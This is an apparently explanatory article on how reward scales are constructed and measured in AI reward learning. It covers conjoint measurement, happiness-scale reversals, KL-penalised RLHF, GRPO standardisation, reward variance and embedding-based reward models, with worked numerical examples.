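The exponentiated scale represents that trade-off as ratios. The odds of a yes are *λ*/*β*. Switching from the lenient to the strict criterion multiplies *β* by 2.72, and each step in quality multiplies *λ* by 2.72. Adding a constant to every *θ* multiplies every *λ* by a constant, so the exponentiated scale has a fixed zero, as length does. The labels show that the same change in difficulty offsets both steps, but they don't determine whether we should call the steps equal differences or equal ratios.

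Ballou illustrates the choice with a factory that rotates workers among machines and records only the output of each worker-machine pair. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs fit an additive structure and scales the workers accordingly. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is attentive multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's.

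Suppose three workers pay attention 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. Switching from a machine that always runs to one that runs half the time offsets the step from 20% to 40%, and also the step from 40% to 80%. The theorist therefore calls the steps equal, while the engineer measures them as 20 and 40 percentage points. Both scales are legitimate interval scales, and the firm must decide which one measures what it cares about. The labels used for reward learning resemble the output records. Developers would need a separate measurement, like the stopwatch readings, to justify one scale over the other. Perhaps they could measure the time a response saves its user.

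These disagreements persist partly because people use the same words for different claims. *Scale Type Revisited (2023)* argues that researchers mean different things by "interval measurement", often without saying so, and therefore disagree about what evidence would demonstrate it.

### Why the conditions are hard to check

Ballou thinks real test data are highly unlikely to meet the conditions for conjoint measurement exactly, and says it is hard to know how close they come. The theory concerns each examinee's exact probability of answering each item correctly, but researchers see only right and wrong answers, and few from each examinee. With so little data, a statistical check will miss many violations of the conditions. Guessing can also distort the pattern of answers, and test makers discard items that don't fit their chosen model, so a good fit partly reflects their selection.

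Labels for reward learning are no easier to check. The comparison of weak, middling and strong responses needs a probability, such as 50%, for one response on one criterion. But a response usually gets only one label per criterion, and an AI judge as consistent as GPT-5.5 would nearly always give the same label again. Researchers would have to estimate these probabilities by pooling similar responses or criteria.

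Even a scale that passes every check may not match what people mean by quality. On an additive scale, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same improvement on an easy item as on a hard one, provided the two discriminate equally. Ballou showed 108 faculty members and graduate students a set of easy mathematics questions and a set of hard ones. He asked whether a student with the easy set or a student with the hard set would have to learn more to go from two right answers out of seven to all seven. Only 15 said that both would have to learn the same amount, as the model implies. Forty-seven chose the student with the hard questions, 13 chose the student with the easy ones, and 33 said the answer was indeterminate. Ballou didn't present this as a scientific survey.

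The choice affects comparisons of progress. Average 2005 reading scores from the Northwest Evaluation Association, which makes school tests, rose by 14.7 points between second and third grade but by only 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Children may learn less as they get older, or the scale may compress differences at the top.

Ballou rescaled mathematics scores from 98,760 students in a southern US state, using a gently curved function that made the median student's gain about equal in every grade. On the original scale, a student who stayed at the 90th percentile between second and third grade gained 0.95 times as much as one who stayed at the 10th. On the new scale, the ratio was 7.9. Similarly, when a developer compares two models that started training at different levels, the choice of scale can change which one appears to have improved more.

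### Reversing an average

Comparing the average rewards of two models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose model A always produces responses of quality 1, while model B produces responses of quality 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The table shows each model's average on the original and exponentiated scales, and its chance of a yes under Rasch's model on an easy criterion (difficulty 0) and a hard one (difficulty 3).

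| | Quality | Exponentiated quality | Yes rate, easy criterion | Yes rate, hard criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, every response | 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 12% |
| Model B, weaker half | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Model B, stronger half | 1.8 | 6.05 | 86% | 23% |
| **Model B, average** | 0.9 | 3.52 | 68% | 14% |

Model A has the higher average on the original scale (1 versus 0.9), but model B has the higher average after exponentiating (3.52 versus 2.72). Both scales give the same ranking of individual responses and the same yes rates.

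A weaker stretch than an exponential can also cause this reversal. B has the higher average whenever the gap between 1 and 1.8 is larger than the gap between 0 and 1. The gaps start at 0.8 and 1, so stretching the upper one by a factor of more than 1.25 relative to the lower one is enough.

A has a higher yes rate on the easy criterion because it avoids bad responses, and B has a higher yes rate on the hard criterion because half its responses are very good. Developers who know which criterion matters can compare yes rates on it without any latent scale. An average reward combines all levels of quality into one number, and the scale determines how much each level counts.

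Some comparisons of averages cannot be reversed by any increasing transformation of the scale. This is true when, at every level of quality, the share of one model's responses that reach that level is at least as large as the other's. This condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Model B would meet it relative to A if B's responses had quality 1 or 1.8. In the original example neither model meets it, because all of A's responses but only half of B's exceed 0.5, while half of B's and none of A's exceed 1.5.

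### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists have argued for years about how this theorem applies to surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The usual analysis treats happiness as a continuous quantity, with thresholds between the answers, and compares the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such data almost never determine which group is happier on average.

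Their earlier working paper of the same title, Bond and Lang (2014), contains a proof. Assume that happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and spreads *s*₁ and *s*₂. Unless the spreads are exactly equal, the cumulative distributions cross at

*u* = (*m*₂*s*₁ − *m*₁*s*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Neither group then dominates the other, so stretching the scale enough on one side of the crossing reverses the order of the means. An exponential function can often do this. If we replace happiness *u* with e^*cu*, with *c* positive, a group's mean becomes e^(*cm* + *c*²*s*²/2). For a large enough *c*, the group with the larger spread has the higher mean. If that group already had the higher mean, the function −e^(−*cu*) reverses the order by stretching the bottom of the scale instead.

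The same result holds when we compare the rewards of AI models instead of groups of people. Suppose two models' rewards follow bell curves, one with mean 1 and spread 1 and the other with mean 0.9 and spread 1.2. After exponentiating with *c* = 1, the averages are 4.48 and 5.05, so the model that was behind is now ahead. Two models will almost never have exactly equal spreads, so if their rewards follow bell curves, some increasing transformation will nearly always reverse the order of their averages.

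In a 2014 paper, Bond and Lang apply the argument to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that gave families in poor American neighbourhoods vouchers to move. Assuming normal distributions, average happiness was 0.60 in the group whose vouchers required a move to a low-poverty area and 0.44 in the control group. But happiness was more spread out in the control group, and transforming the happiness scale with an exponential (*c* = 1.33) made the averages equal. In a comparison of countries, Ghana's rank ranged from happiest to third least happy, depending on how skewed they assumed happiness to be.

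The 2019 version reverses the standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research it covers, using transformations that Bond and Lang consider plausible. It also reports that tests consistently reject the assumption that different groups use the answer categories in the same way. This failure of measurement invariance would undermine the comparisons even if everyone agreed on a scale.

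### How uneven would the scale have to be?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a possible reversal may still be implausible. They show that a reversal requires a factor to have opposite effects in different parts of the happiness distribution. In US data, for example, fewer people were at either extreme of happiness as national income rose, so whether average happiness rose depends on how much weight each extreme gets.

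We can test for this by checking which group has the larger share above each threshold between answers. If the same group is ahead at every threshold, no increasing set of numbers assigned to the answers can reverse the order of the averages. The Moving to Opportunity results pass this test, because families offered the restricted vouchers more often said they were very happy and less often said they were not too happy. Bond and Lang's reversal of this result depends on differences within the answer categories, which the survey didn't measure. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative.

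We can apply the same test to AI models by comparing their yes rates on criteria of different difficulty. Models A and B fail it because A has the higher yes rate on the easy criterion and B has the higher rate on the hard one. The test is useless with only one yes/no question, because the models' order can't reverse.

Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that many reversals require people to use the answer scale very unevenly. Exponentiating answers on a 0 to 10 scale with *c* = 1 makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they examined. *The comparability of subjective scales* gives a reason people might use scales evenly. People who want to be understood will interpret a scale as they expect others to, which would make their answers comparable.

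Later evidence supports part of this reply. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people in the US and UK to place the answers 0 to 10 on a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. The researchers measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. The average was 0.174, which they describe as only mildly non-linear. By the same formula, Kaiser and Vendrik's exponential scale scores 0.63.

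But mild unevenness can still affect results. An exponential scale that scored 0.174 would have a top step about five times as large as its bottom step, although real people's gaps needn't follow that pattern. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and found that plausible transformations could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results. Allowing any increasing transformation raised this to about 60%. Precisely estimated effects were much less likely to change sign, but the relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, changed considerably even under plausible transformations. A claim that one AI model has a higher average reward than another may therefore be safer than a claim that it improved twice as much.

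Evidence about survey scales doesn't transfer directly to yes/no labels. When people give ratings out of 10, we can ask how evenly they spaced the numbers, but yes/no answers involve no numbers whose spacing we could measure. The distances still come from the assumed curve unless other information, such as response times, helps to determine them.

Developers could still use Kaiser and Lepinteur's method, which searches for the mildest transformation that overturns a result. For models A and B, stretching the upper gap by a factor of just over 1.25 relative to the lower one is enough. If B's better responses had quality 1.1 instead of 1.8, the factor would have to exceed 10. The labels can't rule out either stretch, but the larger one would be much harder to defend.

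## Which features of the scale affect the trained model?

Labels may not determine how far to stretch a reward scale, but some uses of the reward don't depend on the amount of stretch. Skalse and colleagues work out which kinds of data leave only ambiguity that doesn't affect a given use.

### Picking the best of several responses

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest reward. Applying any increasing function to the rewards leaves the same response on top, even if the function differs between prompts. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, and a correction like PEBS makes no difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) notes that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n* sampling.

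Developers need more than the order of responses to each prompt when they compare responses to different prompts. Suppose they plan to retrain a model on its own best responses. If they keep the best response to each prompt, the order is enough. If they keep the 1,000 highest-scoring responses overall, they also need the relative reward levels of different prompts, which comparisons within a prompt don't determine. They also need these levels if they block every response with a reward below 0.

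Knowing only the order of rewards can also be too little to choose the best action when outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest average reward. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only order, while averages over random outcomes also depend on the distances between rewards. When an AI agent chooses between a safe plan and a gamble, stretching the scale can change which has the higher average reward, just as it reversed the order of the averages for models A and B.

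Skalse and colleagues also warn that real training may not reach the optimum, so a reward that ranks all policies correctly may be safer than one that only ranks the best policy first.

### Training with a penalty

RLHF usually gives up some reward to keep the trained model π close to the starting model π_ref. It maximises the average reward minus *β* times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses, and it is zero when both models give every response the same probability.

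Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution. The best model gives a response *y* the probability

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The table applies this formula to three responses that start out equally likely.

| Change | Rewards | *β* | Probabilities after training |
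|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Add 5 to every reward | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Double every reward | 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| Halve the penalty | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| Stretch only the upper gap | 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 |

Adding a constant *b* to the rewards for one prompt multiplies every term and *Z* by e^(*b*/*β*), so it has no effect, even if *b* differs between prompts. Multiplying all rewards by a constant *c* is the same as dividing *β* by *c*.

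Adjusting *β* cannot compensate for a nonlinear change to the rewards, even if their order stays the same. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, each step up the scale multiplies the probability by the same factor, whatever *β* is. With rewards 0, 1 and 4, the upper step multiplies it by the cube of the factor for the lower step. Penalised training therefore depends on the ratios of differences between rewards, which are exactly what an interval scale preserves.

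The reward's unit is harmless only if developers choose *β* to suit the reward they are using. Noise in the labels sets the unit, so more consistent raters produce larger reward differences for the same differences in quality. Switching to such raters while keeping the old *β* would move the trained model further from its starting point.

With Bradley-Terry rewards and *β* = 1, two responses that start out equally likely end up with the same odds as in the raters' choices. If raters prefer one of them 75% of the time, the model produces it three times as often as the other. With *β* = 0.1, the model's odds are the raters' odds to the tenth power, which is 59,049 to 1 in this example. At such a low penalty, the top response gets almost all the probability even if its lead is small, so distances matter mainly between responses whose rewards lie within a few multiples of *β* of the highest.

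Shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount is harmless if the model has no influence over which prompts it receives. In a long conversation it has some influence, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose a reward model adds one point to every reply about poetry but not to replies about tax, and training sums the rewards over a conversation. Training would then favour replies that steer users towards poetry.

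### A different unit for each prompt

When raters disagreed more about poems than about factual answers, a quality gap of 1 became a reward gap of 2 for factual answers and 0.5 for poems. Training on these rewards with a single *β* is the same as training on the true qualities with a penalty of *β*/2 for factual prompts and 2*β* for poems.

If *β* is 1 and each prompt has two responses that start out equally likely, training raises the probability of the better factual answer to 88% and that of the better poem to only 62%. The divergence from the starting model is about eleven times as large for the factual prompt (0.33) as for the poetry prompt (0.03).

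The difference matters even more when improving one kind of response makes another worse. Suppose that making responses shorter raises the quality of factual answers by 0.5 and lowers the quality of poems by 1, while the reward rises by 1 for factual answers and falls by 0.5 for poems. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average reward rises by 0.25, so training favours the change even though average quality falls by 0.25.

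No rater judged this trade-off, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Giving less weight to prompts on which people disagree may be a reasonable policy, but here it results from the noise, not from a decision by the developers.

Combining the rewards of several groups of people raises a similar problem. Suppose one group's rewards for responses A and B are 1 and 4, and another group's are 2 and 0. Developers who want to maximise the worse-off group's reward will choose A, whose lowest reward is 1, over B, whose lowest is 0. Adding 5 to all of the second group's rewards doesn't change that group's choices, but the developers will now choose B, whose lowest reward has risen to 4. B has the higher average reward in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every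 set of rewards that fits the preference data.

### Standardising rewards within a prompt

Many developers use an algorithm that rescales the rewards before training on them. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, has the language model write a group of responses to each prompt. It then replaces each reward by an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

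Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative ones less likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that any shift or stretch of the rewards for a prompt cancels out of the advantages. This removes the accidental units of the factual answers and poems but replaces them with another convention, which gives every group of responses the same spread.

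In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only their order matters. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37.

Standardising also hides how far apart the responses are. If seven responses have equal rewards and an eighth has a higher one, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whether the difference in reward is 1 or 0.001. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies AI recommender systems, warns that when the differences within a group are about as small as the estimation error, the advantages are still full-sized but their signs depend on which people happened to respond.

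Rewards from a small number of yes/no criteria are vulnerable to this. Ten well-matched Rasch criteria leave a standard error of 0.63, so eight equally good responses would usually get different quality estimates, and GRPO would train on those differences as if they were real. One alternative in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Groups with small differences then get small advantages, but the relative units of different prompts matter again.

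Vojnovic and Yun also work out the answer probabilities that GRPO training ends with. For a prompt with two possible answers that each start at 50%, with very large groups and *β* = 1, their formula gives the better answer a final probability of 85%, no matter how large the reward gap is. The usual RLHF formula gives it 52% if the gap is 0.1, 73% if the gap is 1 and more than 99.99% if the gap is 10.

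Dividing rewards by their standard deviation *σ* is like changing the penalty from *β* to *βσ*, so the penalty weakens as the model concentrates on one answer and *σ* shrinks. GRPO's penalty also differs in form from the ordinary Kullback-Leibler penalty. If developers subtract the mean reward without dividing by *σ*, and use the ordinary penalty, they recover essentially the RLHF objective.

### What a yes is worth

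With yes/no labels, the advantage GRPO assigns to a yes depends on how many other responses in the group also got a yes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a yes and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a no, where *p* is the share of yeses. In a group of eight with *k* yeses, a yes has an advantage of √((8 − *k*)/*k*).

In this research, an automatic checker usually gives the labels, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, but the arithmetic is the same for human labels. The table also shows the size of the whole update for a prompt, based on Bay and Yearick's (2026) proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals √(*k*(8 − *k*))/8 times a direction that points from the "no" responses towards the "yes" responses.

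| Yeses among 8 | Value of a yes | Value of a no | Update size | Update size without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's total update is largest for a prompt whose labels split evenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as responding most strongly to nearly unanimous groups and hardly at all to contested ones, which fits the value given to the rare label in a group but not the update as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the difference between even and lopsided groups. A prompt with one yes in eight gets 66% of the update of an evenly split prompt, compared with 44% without the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division because it gives lopsided groups this extra weight.

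*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms each maximise the average, over prompts, of some increasing function of the probability of a yes. So choosing an algorithm means choosing a scale for success. The table shows how much a gain of ten percentage points counts on each scale, relative to a gain from 50% to 60%.

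| Algorithm | Approximate scale | 10% to 20% | 50% to 60% | 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which uses the raw labels | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | arcsin √*p* | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance instead | log-odds of *p* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Training only on responses that got a yes | log *p* | 3.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The choice of scale doesn't matter with a single prompt, because every scale has its maximum at the same place. It also wouldn't matter with many prompts if training could reach a 100% success rate on all of them. Otherwise, the scale determines which prompts the model improves on. Davis and Recht say the practical effects are hard to predict, and they see no reason to prefer any of these scales to the plain probability.

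The effect can be large when GRPO includes a penalty. By Mroueh's formula, with *β* = 1, one fully optimised round of training would raise the success rate from 5% to 84% on one prompt and from 50% to 88% on another. If the reward were 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, these rates would rise to only 13% and 73% under the same penalty.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of the division on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates from 64 attempts by a Llama model. If groups were very large, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer (14.3% and 17.0%), because many of these problems then get eight identical labels. They calculated that 44% of all groups of eight would have identical labels and contribute nothing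 to the update.

In the same simulation, average success on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so progress on one couldn't harm another. The simulation therefore doesn't test the trade-offs that arise when one language model answers every problem.

Unanimous groups also cause a bias. If a prompt has a 5% chance of a yes, the groups of eight that aren't unanimous contain 15% yeses on average. In those groups, the mean makes the prompt look easier than it is, so each yes gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without eliminating it.

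Standardising can also change the result when rewards aren't binary. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the predicted final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and the shift didn't consistently grow or shrink as groups got larger. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight.

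### Reward spread and the speed of training

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. But how quickly a model improves also depends on how far apart the rewards are. The formula for penalised training describes only where training would end, and developers often stop long before that, so speed affects the model they get.

Razin and colleagues study *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards across the responses that a language model is likely to write to a prompt. If a reward model gives all of these responses nearly the same reward, the training updates are tiny. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one divided by the cube root of the average variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all rewards by *c* multiplies the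 variance by *c*², so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Their main experiment used a reward model called ArmoRM in place of human raters and treated its rewards as the truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices between the two responses in each pair, varying how many of the pairs came from the language model they planned to train. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM, which kept its ranking of responses but moved the rewards closer together. The table shows three of the five models alongside both versions of ArmoRM.

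| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half the pairs from the language model | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| No pairs from the language model | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The team then used each reward to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Despite its perfect ranking, the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. One of the inaccurate models worked better than ArmoRM during the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

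After one pass, the improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

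The two versions of ArmoRM rank responses in the same order, so a rater who never erred would make the same choices under either. Yet one version trains a model faster. The faster version isn't necessarily a more faithful measure of quality, since a developer could increase the spread of rewards just by stretching the scale where most of the model's responses lie.

Averaging many criteria can also reduce the spread. When an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, scored responses on rubrics in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the average variance within a group was 0.10 for the combined score and 0.17 for the accuracy criteria alone. The paper argues that this weakens the training signal. That applies to algorithms that use raw reward differences, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel any uniform reduction in spread and also enlarge the noise.

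More spread in the rewards doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increases in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce larger increases in the true reward. Which reward model worked best also varied between language models, since the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's typical responses and nearly equal rewards to another's.

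## How do reward models build a continuous reward from embeddings?

During RLHF, a language model generates far more responses than people can judge, and each one needs a reward almost immediately. An embedding-based reward model can provide these rewards because it uses labels to learn a general rule for scoring text.

### From text to a number

A language model first reads the prompt and the response together and represents them as an embedding *h*, usually a vector from its final layer. A small function called a *reward head* then turns the embedding into one number. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, describe the standard linear head:

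reward = *w* · *h* + *b*.

The head multiplies each number in the embedding by its own weight, adds the results and then adds a constant *b*. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the weights are 2 and −1 and *b* is 0.5, a response with the embedding (1.0, 0.2) gets a reward of 2.3, and one with the embedding (0.4, 0.5) gets 0.8.

Developers fit the weights by logistic regression. With yes/no labels, they treat the reward as the log-odds of a yes, so these two responses have 91% and 69% chances of a yes. With comparisons, they treat the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that the first response wins, and the constant *b* cancels. The difference here is 1.5, so the first response should win 82% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards computed from embeddings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes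 reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

Training changes the weights to make the observed labels more probable. If the first response wins, the update adds to the weights a multiple of the difference between the two embeddings, (0.6, −0.3). The multiple is larger when the model gave the winner a lower probability of winning. Developers usually train the language model at the same time, so the embeddings change too.

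### What replaces repeated labels

A fixed set of competitors is easier to score than individual responses because each competitor appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public arena in which people compared 130 language models over 1.7 million times, and each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward learning, the competitors are individual responses, and each usually appears in a single comparison. *N* responses then give only *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating *N* separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*.

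If we fitted a separate score to each response, the scores wouldn't be finite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) cites a 1957 condition that finite Bradley-Terry estimates exist only if we can't divide the competitors into two groups such that one group never beats the other. A pair of responses compared once always fails this condition, because the loser has never won.

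Embeddings let a reward model learn a continuous reward from yes/no labels by pooling the labels of similar responses. If forty responses have nearly identical embeddings and one label each, and 32 of those labels are yes, the model gives each response a reward of about 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. It gives about the same reward to a new, unlabelled response with a similar embedding. Statisticians used the same idea in the 1970s to predict how a new sports team would do from features such as its budget.

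This only works if responses with similar embeddings have similar quality. The method relies on that assumption instead of repeated labels, but one label per response can't test it well, because it can't separate differences between responses from randomness in the judging. For example, if every rater would approve of the same 32 responses and reject the other eight, the reward of 1.39 is wrong for all forty.

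### When the rewards converge

Sun and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that few comparisons have a win probability very close to 0 or 1. Under these assumptions, a suitable neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the differences between true rewards over most of the embedding space.

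The condition on win probabilities matters because, as Thurstone explained, a small error in a nearly unanimous win rate produces a large error in distance. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

The theorem also gives a rate of convergence, which is very slow for long embeddings. With a moderately smooth reward function (smoothness 2, in the theorem's terms) and the most favourable distribution of win probabilities the theorem covers, halving the bound on the prediction error takes about 11 times as many comparisons for an embedding of 10 numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an embedding of 2,000, it takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many. Reward models learn faster than this in practice, probably because quality depends on far fewer directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a realistic dataset is large enough.

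Sun and colleagues conclude that the learned reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. But if raters compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. Consider a feature that is 1 for every response to a request for a poem and 0 for every response about tax. Both responses in a pair have the same value, so no comparison changes the feature's weight. If the weight starts at 0.3, every poem keeps a bonus of 0.3 unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards 0. The relative reward of poems and tax advice therefore depends on the starting weights and the penalty.

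Comparing responses to different prompts would fix this, and Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid it. In their experiments, such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But the labels in these experiments came from existing reward models, and people may find it much harder to judge between responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a piece of tax advice.

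### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also question whether reward models need Bradley-Terry. They argue that a reward only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*. Correct order is enough for best-of-*n* sampling, but penalised training also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

If the reward only needs to rank responses, we can use a simpler method. We label every winner "yes" and every loser "no", ignore which responses were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the labels from the embedding. We then use the log-odds of a "yes" as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent, so the reward preserves the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

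For example, suppose that half of all opponents have a reward of −2 and half have a reward of 2.

| True reward | Chance of beating a random opponent | Classifier's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.74 |

The two true gaps are equal, but the classifier's upper gap is 1.6 times its lower one. A different mix of opponents would change these distances.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They turned each response into an embedding with the small model Gemma 2B and fitted three kinds of head to the embeddings: a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. They then used each reward to pick the best of 500 responses to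 a prompt. An existing reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% were wrong. The classifiers' advantage is surprising because the researchers generated label errors with a logistic formula, so the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a finite number of noisy labels, the correct model still wasn't always the best way to find the order. The experiments don't show which method better recovers the distances between rewards, because picking the best response depends only on their order.

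### Yes or no to a stated principle

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on yes/no labels that each concern one *principle*, such as clarity or accuracy. The NVIDIA team started with comments that more than 7,000 people wrote on pairs of AI responses. An AI model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the principles each comment mentioned and whether the response satisfied them. The team dropped answers marked "partially" and kept a principle only if all three people who commented on a response raised it in similar words. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels, and a majority of them agreed with 88.9% of the labels.

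The reward model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is the log-odds of "Yes", calculated as the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". The model has no separate reward head.

| Training and use | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 78.5% | 68.9% |
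| Yes/no labels about helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no labels about many principles | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| The same model, always asked about accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |

All four rows use the same source of prompts and responses, and both benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Replacing comparisons with yes/no labels about helpfulness made only a small difference. Most of the improvement came from using many principles and, on JudgeBench, from choosing which principle to ask about in each category of question. For reasoning questions the team asked about "ethical compliance", which isn't obviously relevant to reasoning, so the gain from choosing principles may not carry over to other tasks.

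Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of a yes as the reward, rather than its probability. Both rank responses identically, but log-odds put more distance between probabilities near 0 or 1. In their simulation of GRPO, a response with a yes probability above 99% had 3.3 times the average influence on the update with log-odds and 1.9 times with probabilities. They prefer log-odds partly for this reason, and partly because a general bias towards "Yes" then adds roughly the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts that shared amount.

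Developers often filter the labels first, so the log-odds may differ from those of a typical rater saying yes. For the helpfulness version, Wang and colleagues kept only responses that all three raters had placed on the same side. If each of three independent raters has an 80% chance of saying yes to a response, all three say yes 51.2% of the time and all three say no 0.8% of the time, so 98.5% of unanimous results are yes. Filtering therefore triples the log-odds, from 1.39 to 4.16, without any change in the raters' opinions.

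A second version of the reward model, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons step by step before it answers. The software returns only the 20 most probable next words, and if either "Yes" or "No" is missing, the reward is set to −50. The team wanted to discourage extreme certainty, but a response that almost certainly deserves a yes could get the lowest reward because "No" is too improbable to make the top 20.

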